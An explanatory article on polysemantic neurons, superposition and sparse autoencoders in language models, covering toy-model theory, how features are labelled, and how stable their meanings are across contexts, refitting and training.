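# Polysemanticity and the stability of learned features in language models

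## Neurons, features and three senses of "the same meaning"

A unit inside a neural network is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic when it responds to one. The distinction matters to interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs by describing their internal parts. For example, one neuron might represent French text, and another pattern of activity might represent a request that the model should refuse. These descriptions are useful only if the parts keep their meanings. A researcher who labels a part after reading a few hundred snippets of text will want to use the label on other text and on later versions of the model. Whether that is safe depends on how stable features are, and answering that clearly requires first defining what a feature is and what counts as its meaning staying the same.

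### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token.

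Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the field its usual picture of how these vectors develop. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, and leaving out some rescaling steps it does this:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The first part, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" reflects the words before it as well as the word itself. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits.

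A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer, together with its input and output weights. The MLP computes W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. Each row of W₁ yields one number, and σ acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The MLP then multiplies the matching column of W₂ by the result and adds the product to the residual stream.

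Because σ treats each coordinate separately, the coordinates of this hidden layer are natural places to look for meaning, unlike those of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors a model starts with. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that come next are multiplied by its inverse, the model behaves exactly as before, though every coordinate now holds a different number.

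### Features, and what polysemanticity is not

If single coordinates need not mean anything, directions still might. The common working assumption is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is a fixed vector that stands for one property of the text, and each α is the strength of that property at the token in question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, regard this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Two tools rest on it directly. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property off activations. Steering is the addition of a direction to the activations in order to change what the model does.

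The word "feature" has never had one definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the word with the third in mind but don't commit to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers apply the word to neurons, directions and nodes in a circuit. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), part of the trouble is that "feature" can refer either to a vehicle, the internal thing that carries information, or to a content, what the information is about. In these terms, the stability question is whether the same vehicle keeps carrying the same content.

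Two narrower terms avoid most of the confusion. An underlying feature is a property that, if the theory is right, the model represents whether or not any method finds it. A sparse feature is a unit that a sparse autoencoder (explained below) has learned, and it is only a candidate for an underlying feature. Many papers call sparse features latents.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues also think decomposability matters more than whether features are directions. Decomposability means that each feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. Without it, a feature's label would need an exception for every combination of other features that changes its meaning.

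Neurons often make bad features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each drive it to a large value and if intervening on those values affects the model's behaviour for both concepts. Looser uses of the term omit the second condition. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model stores more underlying features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not perpendicular.

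Polysemanticity in a unit is separate from ambiguity in a word. "Bank" may mean a lender or the side of a river, depending on the sentence. A unit that fires on "bank" in financial news but not in sentences about rivers is still monosemantic, even though the word is ambiguous. The neuron that responds to Korean and to HTTP requests is polysemantic, though neither input is ambiguous. Barez and colleagues include this distinction in their definition of a concept, under which identifying the concept present may require context, but the concept itself is the same wherever it appears.

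A unit that fires on the token "bank" in every sentence is hard to classify. It has one meaning if we describe it as detecting a string of letters, but two if we describe it as detecting concepts (a riverbank and a financial institution). So whether a unit is monosemantic always depends on how we describe what it detects, and people who disagree about this may partly be disagreeing about how detailed the description should be.

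### The sparse autoencoder

To find better units than neurons, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, on the activations of a language model whose own weights stay frozen. The SAE is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

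z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. The vector z has one entry for each sparse feature, and nearly all the entries are zero for any given token. Entry z_i is how strongly sparse feature i fires. Column i of W_dec, written d_i, is that feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction, scaled by z_i. So ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, which has the same form as the weighted sum above, with learned vectors in place of the theory's underlying features.

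The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. With that many vectors on offer there are endless ways of adding some of them up to h, and only the demand for sparsity narrows the choice. Training therefore minimises a reconstruction error together with, in most versions, a penalty on z:

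L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · penalty(z)

In the ReLU version, σ is the ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the strengths, ‖z‖₁. Every active feature adds to this penalty, so training pushes a feature's strength to zero unless the feature improves the reconstruction enough to offset what it adds. Researchers don't use the more obvious penalty, a plain count of active features, because its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent therefore can't reduce it, as Barez and colleagues explain. With the sum, an SAE could lower the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the decoder vectors long, so researchers normally hold each decoder vector to length one. The penalty also makes features fire more weakly than they should, even when the property is plainly there.

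The TopK version drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest encoder scores for each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. Gerasimov and colleagues use 16,384 features with k = 64 in their main set-up, so at most 64 features can fire on a token. Whether a feature fires therefore depends on the other features' scores as well as its own, whereas in a ReLU SAE it depends only on its own. This affects stability, because a feature whose score hasn't changed can stop firing in a new context if 64 others score higher there.

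In both versions, the loss depends only on the activations at one place in the model. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because a feature's effects on the model's output can then serve as an independent check.

### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. The standard way to name a feature is to run the language model over a large body of text, record how strongly the feature activates at every token, and read the snippets where it activates most strongly. If those snippets are all about refrigeration, researchers call it the refrigeration feature.

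Because there are thousands of features to name, researchers use another language model to describe them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. One model receives up to ten of the feature's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its range of nonzero strengths, and writes a description. Each example is a token with up to 32 tokens before it. A second model then predicts whether the feature fires in a fresh excerpt, using only the description and the excerpt. Some excerpts are deliberately hard because the feature is silent in them but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. Simulation scoring instead tests predictions of how strongly the feature fires. In the version in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a model predicts the strength at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation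 between the predicted and actual values.

A description based only on the strongest examples may fit those very well but reveal little about weaker firing, which is why the first of these pipelines samples from the whole range. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, raise a more basic objection. Even an accurate description of the text in which a feature fires doesn't show how the model's computation would change without that feature.

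### Three things that can stay the same

A feature's "meaning" may thus refer to at least three things. The first is its firing pattern, which is the set of tokens and contexts that activate it, and how strongly. The second is its decoder direction, the vector d_i. The third is its downstream effect, the change in the model's output from removing or adding the feature. Liu and Deng tie the first two to separate sets of weights, since the encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder determines what goes into the residual stream when it does. The third depends on the decoder direction and on every later layer of the model.

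Researchers measure a feature's downstream effect by steering with it or ablating it. To ablate a feature, they subtract its contribution, z_i d_i, from the residual stream and measure what changes. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts it from the original activation and leaves the rest in place, so that the SAE's reconstruction errors do not affect the result.

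A feature's firing pattern and its effect may even need different labels. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, promotes "cute" and "lovely". Neither "cat feature" nor "cuteness feature" describes both its firing pattern and its effect.

A hypothetical feature illustrates how much the three senses of "the same meaning" can differ. It fires on "bank" in financial text, and adding its decoder direction to the residual stream raises the logits of "loan" and "deposit".

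A feature's firing pattern can change while its decoder direction stays the same. For example, before the encoder adds its bias, a feature might score 5 on "bank" in a market report and 2 on "bank" in a sentence about a river. With a bias of −3, the ReLU returns 2 and 0, so the feature fires only in the market report. With a bias of −1, it returns 4 and 1, so the feature fires in both. Because the decoder direction is unchanged, adding a fixed amount of it by hand at a given token has the same effect under either bias.

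If we restore the bias, freeze the model up to the layer where the SAE sits, and train only the later layers to answer in Spanish, the SAE still receives the same activations on any given text. The feature therefore fires as before, and its decoder vector is unchanged. But that vector may now raise the probability of "préstamo" instead of "loan".

The decoder direction can also change by itself. If we rotate the residual stream throughout a model and compensate in all the weights that read from it or write to it, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe for embeddings, the new model gives the same output on every input, setting normalisation aside. The feature fires on the same tokens with the same effect, but its decoder vector may be nearly perpendicular to the old one. There is also no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to share coordinates, so comparing their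 vectors directly would be just as misleading. A smaller version of the problem can occur within one model, if a second SAE learns the old direction plus a component that has no effect on the later layers.

Published measures track different senses of "the same meaning". Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if a similar decoder direction appears in other SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures how comparable a feature's downstream effects are across contexts. A feature that passes one of these tests could still fail the other.

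### Four kinds of change

Researchers test stability under four kinds of change, and the kinds differ in what they hold fixed.

The mildest change is a new context. The model and the SAE stay the same and only the surrounding text differs, so the feature's decoder direction cannot change. The new text may still change when the feature fires and how it then affects the output.

The second is a refitted dictionary, which comes from training a new SAE on the same language model's activations. The new run may use a different dictionary size or a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Since the units come out in no particular order, the comparison needs a rule for matching old features to new ones. The model has not changed, so its underlying features cannot have changed either. Any difference comes from the method, or from activations that allow more than one good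 decomposition.

Further pretraining changes the model itself. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. During it, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different points in training. All three kinds of meaning can shift together between two checkpoints. The researcher also has to choose between keeping the old SAE, which may fit the newer activations badly, and training a new one, which adds the variation that refitting causes. A crosscoder, which is an SAE with one dictionary shared across several checkpoints or models, is meant to avoid this choice.

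Fine-tuning is a later and usually much shorter round of training on selected data, for instance to make a model follow instructions. It raises the same difficulty about dictionaries. But the fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained model's weights, and therefore from its coordinates, so a researcher can at least test whether a direction from the pretrained model still works.

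## Theory and toy models of polysemantic neurons

Nobody has a list of a language model's underlying features, which makes it hard to check why a given neuron mixes several of them. Researchers therefore study toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose. This work has produced more than one explanation for mixed neurons and some idea of when a sparse autoencoder can undo the mixing.

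### Superposition in a small network

In the main model of Elhage and colleagues, the input x is a list of the strengths of n features. Each strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products between all these directions. Output i is therefore the strength of feature i plus whatever leaks in from features whose directions overlap with W_i. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance I_i that stands for how much it matters to the task:

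L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the final ReLU, the network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the others, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it does this only when features are dense. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five dimensions on 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. As they raised the sparsity, the networks began to store more than five features. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and at high sparsity every feature shared a dimension. A smaller network with five features and two dimensions kept two features when the data were dense, four at 80% sparsity, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, at 90%.

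Storing another feature reduces the error on that feature but adds error to any feature whose direction overlaps with it. In the linear network, positive and negative overlaps of the same size add the same error, and storing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the total error. The ReLU can make this worthwhile because it sets negative outputs to zero, so a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is on. A negative bias b can remove small positive leaks between features in the same way. When several features are on at once, the leaks add up, so storing more features than dimensions depends on sparsity.

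### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three equally important features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. With b = 0,

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. If a feature that is on has strength 1, the network does the following:

| Features on | Hidden activation h | Before the ReLU | Output |
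|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network rebuilds any single feature perfectly. It returns two features at half their strength, and it can't tell all three from none.

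How well the triangle works depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are on and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output p for the third, for an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the lower average error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, its average error is about 0.004, against 0.048 for dropping a feature.

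Each coordinate of the hidden activation is a mixture:

h₁ = x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

h₂ = (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃)

The first coordinate rises with feature 1 and falls with the other two. The second rises with feature 2, falls with feature 3 and doesn't depend on feature 1. These patterns come from the triangle's orientation, which is arbitrary. If we turn the whole triangle by 30 degrees, the first coordinate becomes (√3/2)(x₁ − x₂), which doesn't depend on feature 3. The angles between the directions haven't changed, so WᵀW hasn't either, and each input still produces the same output as before.

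This changes if a ReLU acts on h itself. In the original position, the ReLU turns feature 1 into (1, 0) and feature 2 into (0, 0.87), which are perpendicular. After the turn, it gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), which overlap. The two positions are now different networks with different losses, so training can favor some axes over others, and single coordinates are worth studying. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, its neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as sparsity rose.

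Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, work out how much superposition can reduce the loss in a close relative of this model. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, because it is easier to analyse. Without superposition, the best possible reduction in loss is proportional to pD, where D is the number of hidden dimensions. With a cubic activation and enough features, it is proportional to pD³, provided that p is below roughly 1/D³. In that range, a network that stores D³ features will have, on average, at most one of them on at a time. For less sparse data, their upper and lower bounds no longer match.

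Real features aren't independent, and their correlations affect which of them share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tend to store features that occur together in perpendicular directions, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always appeared together. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so the overlaps were between the sets. A researcher who tested such a network only on inputs with features from one set would see almost no superposition. If language models behave similarly, a unit could look monosemantic in one kind of text but turn out to be polysemantic in another.

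### Which features get a dimension of their own

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a scarce resource that training divides among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and is defined as 0 if the network doesn't store the feature. Each feature in the triangle above has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three together use up the two available dimensions. In general, the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

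At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a partial share, since otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount when the feature has nearly all of one, and it gets nothing if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less. Partial shares require diminishing returns. If each additional bit of capacity reduces the loss by more than the last, the best allocation gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing, and no superposition occurs.

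To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analyse a network that computes with features instead of merely storing them. The target is Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and the network has to approximate it by squaring and adding up too few hidden units. If each feature has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ, its expected loss (with the best bias) is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

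The first sum is the error in the features' own effects. The second comes from interactions between pairs of features that exist in the network but not in the data. Sparse features have a large κ, so the first sum dominates, and the network represents more features by letting them overlap. In the best solution, a feature gets its own dimension if v_i is above a threshold τ, which depends on the number of dimensions. The feature is dropped if v_i is below 2τ/(κ − 1) and shares dimensions if v_i is in between. For a normally distributed feature, κ = 3 and the two cutoffs coincide, so no features share. If the feature is normally distributed but on only a tenth of the time, κ is 30 and the range for sharing runs from about 0.07τ to τ.

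So the most important features should be the easiest to find intact, and a catalogue of neurons that respond to a single feature would be biased towards them. But a sum of squares doesn't change when we rotate the hidden layer, so the solution determines only the angles between features, not what any one hidden unit responds to.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage of space

A neuron can be polysemantic even if no two features overlap. In a layer of two neurons, two features with perpendicular directions will both affect both neurons if those directions are diagonal to the neuron axes. Scherlis and colleagues mention this case but set it aside. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* adds two other cases, one in which the network represents features nonlinearly and one in which its representation isn't composed of features at all.

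Chance is another possible cause. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that a network with enough neurons for every feature can still put two features on the same neuron because of its random initial weights. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives it in a network that again computes ReLU(WᵀWx), but with m neurons for n features, where m is at least as large as n. Each training input contains a single feature. The loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations. Because that sum changes under rotation, the penalty distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, even though the hidden layer has no ReLU.

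Consider the weight w that connects feature i to one neuron. If we ignore the other features and a constant factor, training changes the size of w at the rate

(1 − ‖W_i‖²)|w| − λ

The first term pushes W_i towards length one by changing each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink, and this cut-off rises as W_i approaches length one. Eventually only one weight remains nonzero, most likely the one that was largest at the start, so only that weight's neuron represents feature i.

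A neuron can become polysemantic if two features have their largest starting weights on it. In a model with n features and m neurons, the chance that a given pair of features shares a neuron in this way is 1/m. Half the time the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and only the one with the larger weight stays on the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, and the output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing in the loss pushes the features apart. Multiplying the n(n − 1)/2 pairs by 1/(2m) gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 and four in a network of 4,096. With 256 features, the expected number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,384 neurons.

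The derivation depends heavily on each input having only one feature. Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs cancel when they occur together, which would create pressure during training to separate them. The derivation doesn't establish how often they would have to occur together for that to happen. The penalty may not be essential, since Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. This fits with *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, in which Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training with noise adds implicit terms to the loss that make neurons fire sparsely.

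Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) provide separate evidence that some polysemanticity is avoidable. By changing which local minimum training reached, they made toy models more monosemantic without increasing the loss. Giving the models more neurons per layer also helped, though it increased the compute needed to run them.

How stable a mixed neuron should be depends on why it formed. If two features share a neuron because of how important they are and how often they coincide, a second network trained on the same data might well pair them again. A pairing that came from the random starting weights would probably not recur. This prediction is about retraining the network, which is a separate issue from the instability that SAEs show when researchers refit them to one fixed model.

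### When a sparse autoencoder finds the true features

If a layer's activation is h = Wx, the ideal SAE would return x. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study when this happens in an SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. According to their first theorem, using the true directions as the dictionary minimises the reconstruction error if the SAE has at least as many units as there are features and the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The units then have strengths ReLU(WᵀWx), which is also the toy model's output, so the SAE makes the errors in the table above even with the right dictionary.

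One of their examples shows a problem with judging an SAE by its loss. Feature 1 has its own dimension, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation with zero error. But feature 3 is missing, and feature 1, the weakest of the three, now appears to be the strongest.

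The theorem seems too strong for polygons. When two features of the triangle are on, the true dictionary reconstructs only half of h. An SAE with a fourth unit could instead use the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and reconstruct every activation perfectly, which would give it a lower loss. But its second unit would be polysemantic, because it would fire on feature 2 and on feature 3. A sparsity penalty would count against this dictionary, because feature 2 alone activates two of its units but only one in the true dictionary.

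Cui and colleagues prove that recovery works in one limit. If no two directions have a positive overlap and S approaches 1, the true dictionary is optimal and the SAE returns the true strengths. If the SAE also has exactly as many units as there are features, the true dictionary is the only optimal one, apart from reorderings. In this limit, almost every input has at most one feature on, and a single feature passes through the ReLU unchanged. In practice, an SAE may use 64 features on one token. Recovery might be possible under weaker conditions if features fall into mutually perpendicular groups, since only features in the same group can interfere. For ordinary sparsity, Cui and colleagues propose giving the more polysemantic dimensions less weight in the SAE's loss, and they report that this makes its features more monosemantic.

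*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes two rounds of compression. A layer first compresses what the task requires into a limited width, and the SAE is then trained to describe the result compactly. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) show in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that the second round can create polysemantic units even when the model has no superposition. They rule out superposition by assuming that the model's features, which they call concepts, are perpendicular. The rate is the average number of active units, and the distortion is the squared reconstruction error. They score each unit's polysemanticity as one minus the square of its largest cosine similarity with any true concept, then average the scores over the dictionary.

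That a trade-off exists follows from the definitions, because requiring monosemantic units can only shrink the set of SAEs to choose from. The more informative result says when the price is above zero. Take three concepts and an SAE with two units, both of which may be active at once. It could devote one unit to concept j and the other to concept k. Or it could replace the unit for j with one that stands for i and j together. The joint unit saves an error whenever i and j both occur, and causes one whenever j occurs without i. It therefore gives the lower loss if

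p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

where each p is the probability that exactly the listed concepts occur. Put simply, the SAE should merge i into j if j usually comes with i. For instance, if the word "plaintiff" appears mostly in court documents, an SAE that is short of units does better with one for "plaintiff in a court document" than with one for the word. Since the probabilities belong to the text, an SAE trained on a different mixture of documents could learn different units from the same language model. These results depend on the SAE having too few units or too small a budget of active ones, and the closed-form calculations also need each concept to be either fully on or off.

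Mencattini and colleagues then use the trade-off to test measures of interpretability. A good measure of polysemanticity should fall as an SAE's budgets for rate and distortion loosen. On published TopK SAEs for Google's Gemma models, scores based on descriptions written by a language model moved the wrong way in 89% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. None of the widely used measures clearly passed. However, the theorem concerns the best SAE for each budget, and trained SAEs may fall short of that, which weakens this evidence against the measures.

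The shape of the data also limits which concepts neurons can isolate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of activations instead of a direction. A single ReLU unit responds on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. Requiring several units to fire together selects a smaller region, but that region is always convex. If other examples lie among those of the concept, no finite combination of units can exclude them. When a concept can be separated this way, suitable units exist, but training may still fail to find them.

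### The assumption behind the toy models

In the toy models of superposition, capacity and chance, feature i is entry i of the input. It means the same thing in every example because researchers generated the data that way. Training can mix these features or drop them, but it can't make one feature's meaning depend on the others. We therefore can't learn from these models whether language models contain features with fixed meanings, which researchers still dispute. The models do show that if such features exist, we should expect polysemantic neurons.

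Mixed neurons don't show that a model has fixed features, since chance or a rotated set of directions would also produce mixed neurons. For superposition, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) requires evidence that the directions aren't perpendicular and that a stated decoder can recover the features. Showing that there are more recoverable features than dimensions would also require counting them. Labels on neurons provide none of this evidence. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an apparently mixed neuron may be detecting a single pattern for which people have no word. This possibility doesn't arise in a toy model, because the researcher has already decided what the features are.

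## Reading neurons from the text that activates them

Researchers often label a neuron in a real language model the same way they label a sparse feature, by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The label then depends on which text they ran through the model, and on the small part of that text that produced the neuron's strongest activations.

### One neuron and four datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading such labels can be. They ran BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, on sentences from four datasets: Wikipedia, a collection of books, Quora questions, and a question-answering benchmark. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a clear common theme within a dataset, but the theme changed from one dataset to another, so someone who saw only one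 dataset would have had no reason to doubt the label.

To see how common this illusion was, they annotated the sentences that most strongly activated 25 neurons and 33 random directions. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and the random directions produced the same illusion.

The illusion arises partly because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. We can picture each sentence as a point in space, and a neuron's activation as how far the point lies in a fixed direction. The sentences that activate the neuron most are the points farthest in that direction. These points are often close together, so they tend to share a theme whichever direction we pick. But each dataset covers only a narrow part of the space of possible sentences, and different datasets cover different parts, so the same direction picks out one theme in Wikipedia and another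 in a set of Quora questions. Annotators also add to the illusion because they sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

For example, suppose a direction measures the sum of how much a sentence is about music and how much it is about law. Sentences in album reviews hardly differ in their legal content, so the ones that score highest will be those most about music. In court reports, the sentences that score highest will be those most about law. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would wrongly conclude that the direction measures only music or only law.

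Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of concept. A direction tracks a global concept in all text, a dataset-level concept within one dataset, and a local concept only in a small region of the space. A researcher can't tell which kind a direction tracks from a list of top sentences from one dataset.

Their neurons were coordinates of BERT's embeddings, and there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful there than in an MLP's hidden layer. But MLP neurons also respond to multiple patterns. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

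### Neurons for word sequences and neurons for languages

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues instead chose a property first and then looked for MLP neurons that respond to it. They used k-sparse probes, which can each use at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe finds the single neuron that best separates text with the property from text without it. They trained probes for more than 100 properties on seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

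Some of the probes looked for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different when they appear separately. For each compound, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that fired on it but not on other pairs containing only one of its words. These neurons looked monosemantic until the researchers tested them on a much wider range of text and found that they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"). Its strongest examples show little of this variety, since 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

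A model can still use such neurons by combining them. Three neurons in one layer each fire on "social security" and on many other sequences, but the other sequences differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination that Gurnee and colleagues observed. This fits the theory of superposition, in which features can best share neurons if they rarely occur together. Two-word sequences never do, because only one can end at a given token. The first quarter of the layers also have the large input weights and negative biases that the theory predicts.

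Other neurons seemed to have one meaning. Context neurons respond to nearly every token in a certain kind of text, such as French, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in the model with a billion parameters fires on it only in Go code.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons. They fixed a neuron's activation at zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss rose clearly in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8% in the smallest model, but only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 40 times as many neurons, so the processing of French may be spread across many of them.

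Even so, Gurnee and colleagues say that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons don't fire on code comments. Some labels were too narrow. Neurons that seemed to respond to certain types of athletes actually responded to whole sports. The exception was the hockey neuron, which appears to respond to Canada.

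Rare second meanings are especially hard to find. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it detects), yet more than half of its activations were on section titles. This can happen when paper titles are much rarer in ordinary text than in the test set. Suppose title tokens make up one token in a thousand in ordinary text, and a neuron fires on all of them and on one in a thousand of the other tokens. Then 99.9% of its activations are on titles in a test set with equal numbers of title and other tokens, but only about half are in ordinary text.

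Researchers can also overcount polysemantic neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to text containing words with several senses. For the flagged neurons, about 57% of pairs of activating inputs shared a word form, so these neurons may simply be detecting a word such as "bank". The share would probably be lower in ordinary text, where two random inputs are less likely to contain the same ambiguous word.

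### Explanations written by a language model

Labelling every neuron in a model by hand would take too long, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the researchers gave GPT-4 the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated a neuron most strongly and asked it to explain what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then scored the explanation by predicting the neuron's activations from it, the original version of simulation scoring.

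Most explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. In layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147 on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated it most strongly. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718. But the search adjusted each direction to increase its score, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

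A low score is hard to interpret. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may represent a single concept that people have no word for, as OpenAI acknowledges. GPT-4 may also have missed a simple pattern, since its explanations were worse than human-written ones.

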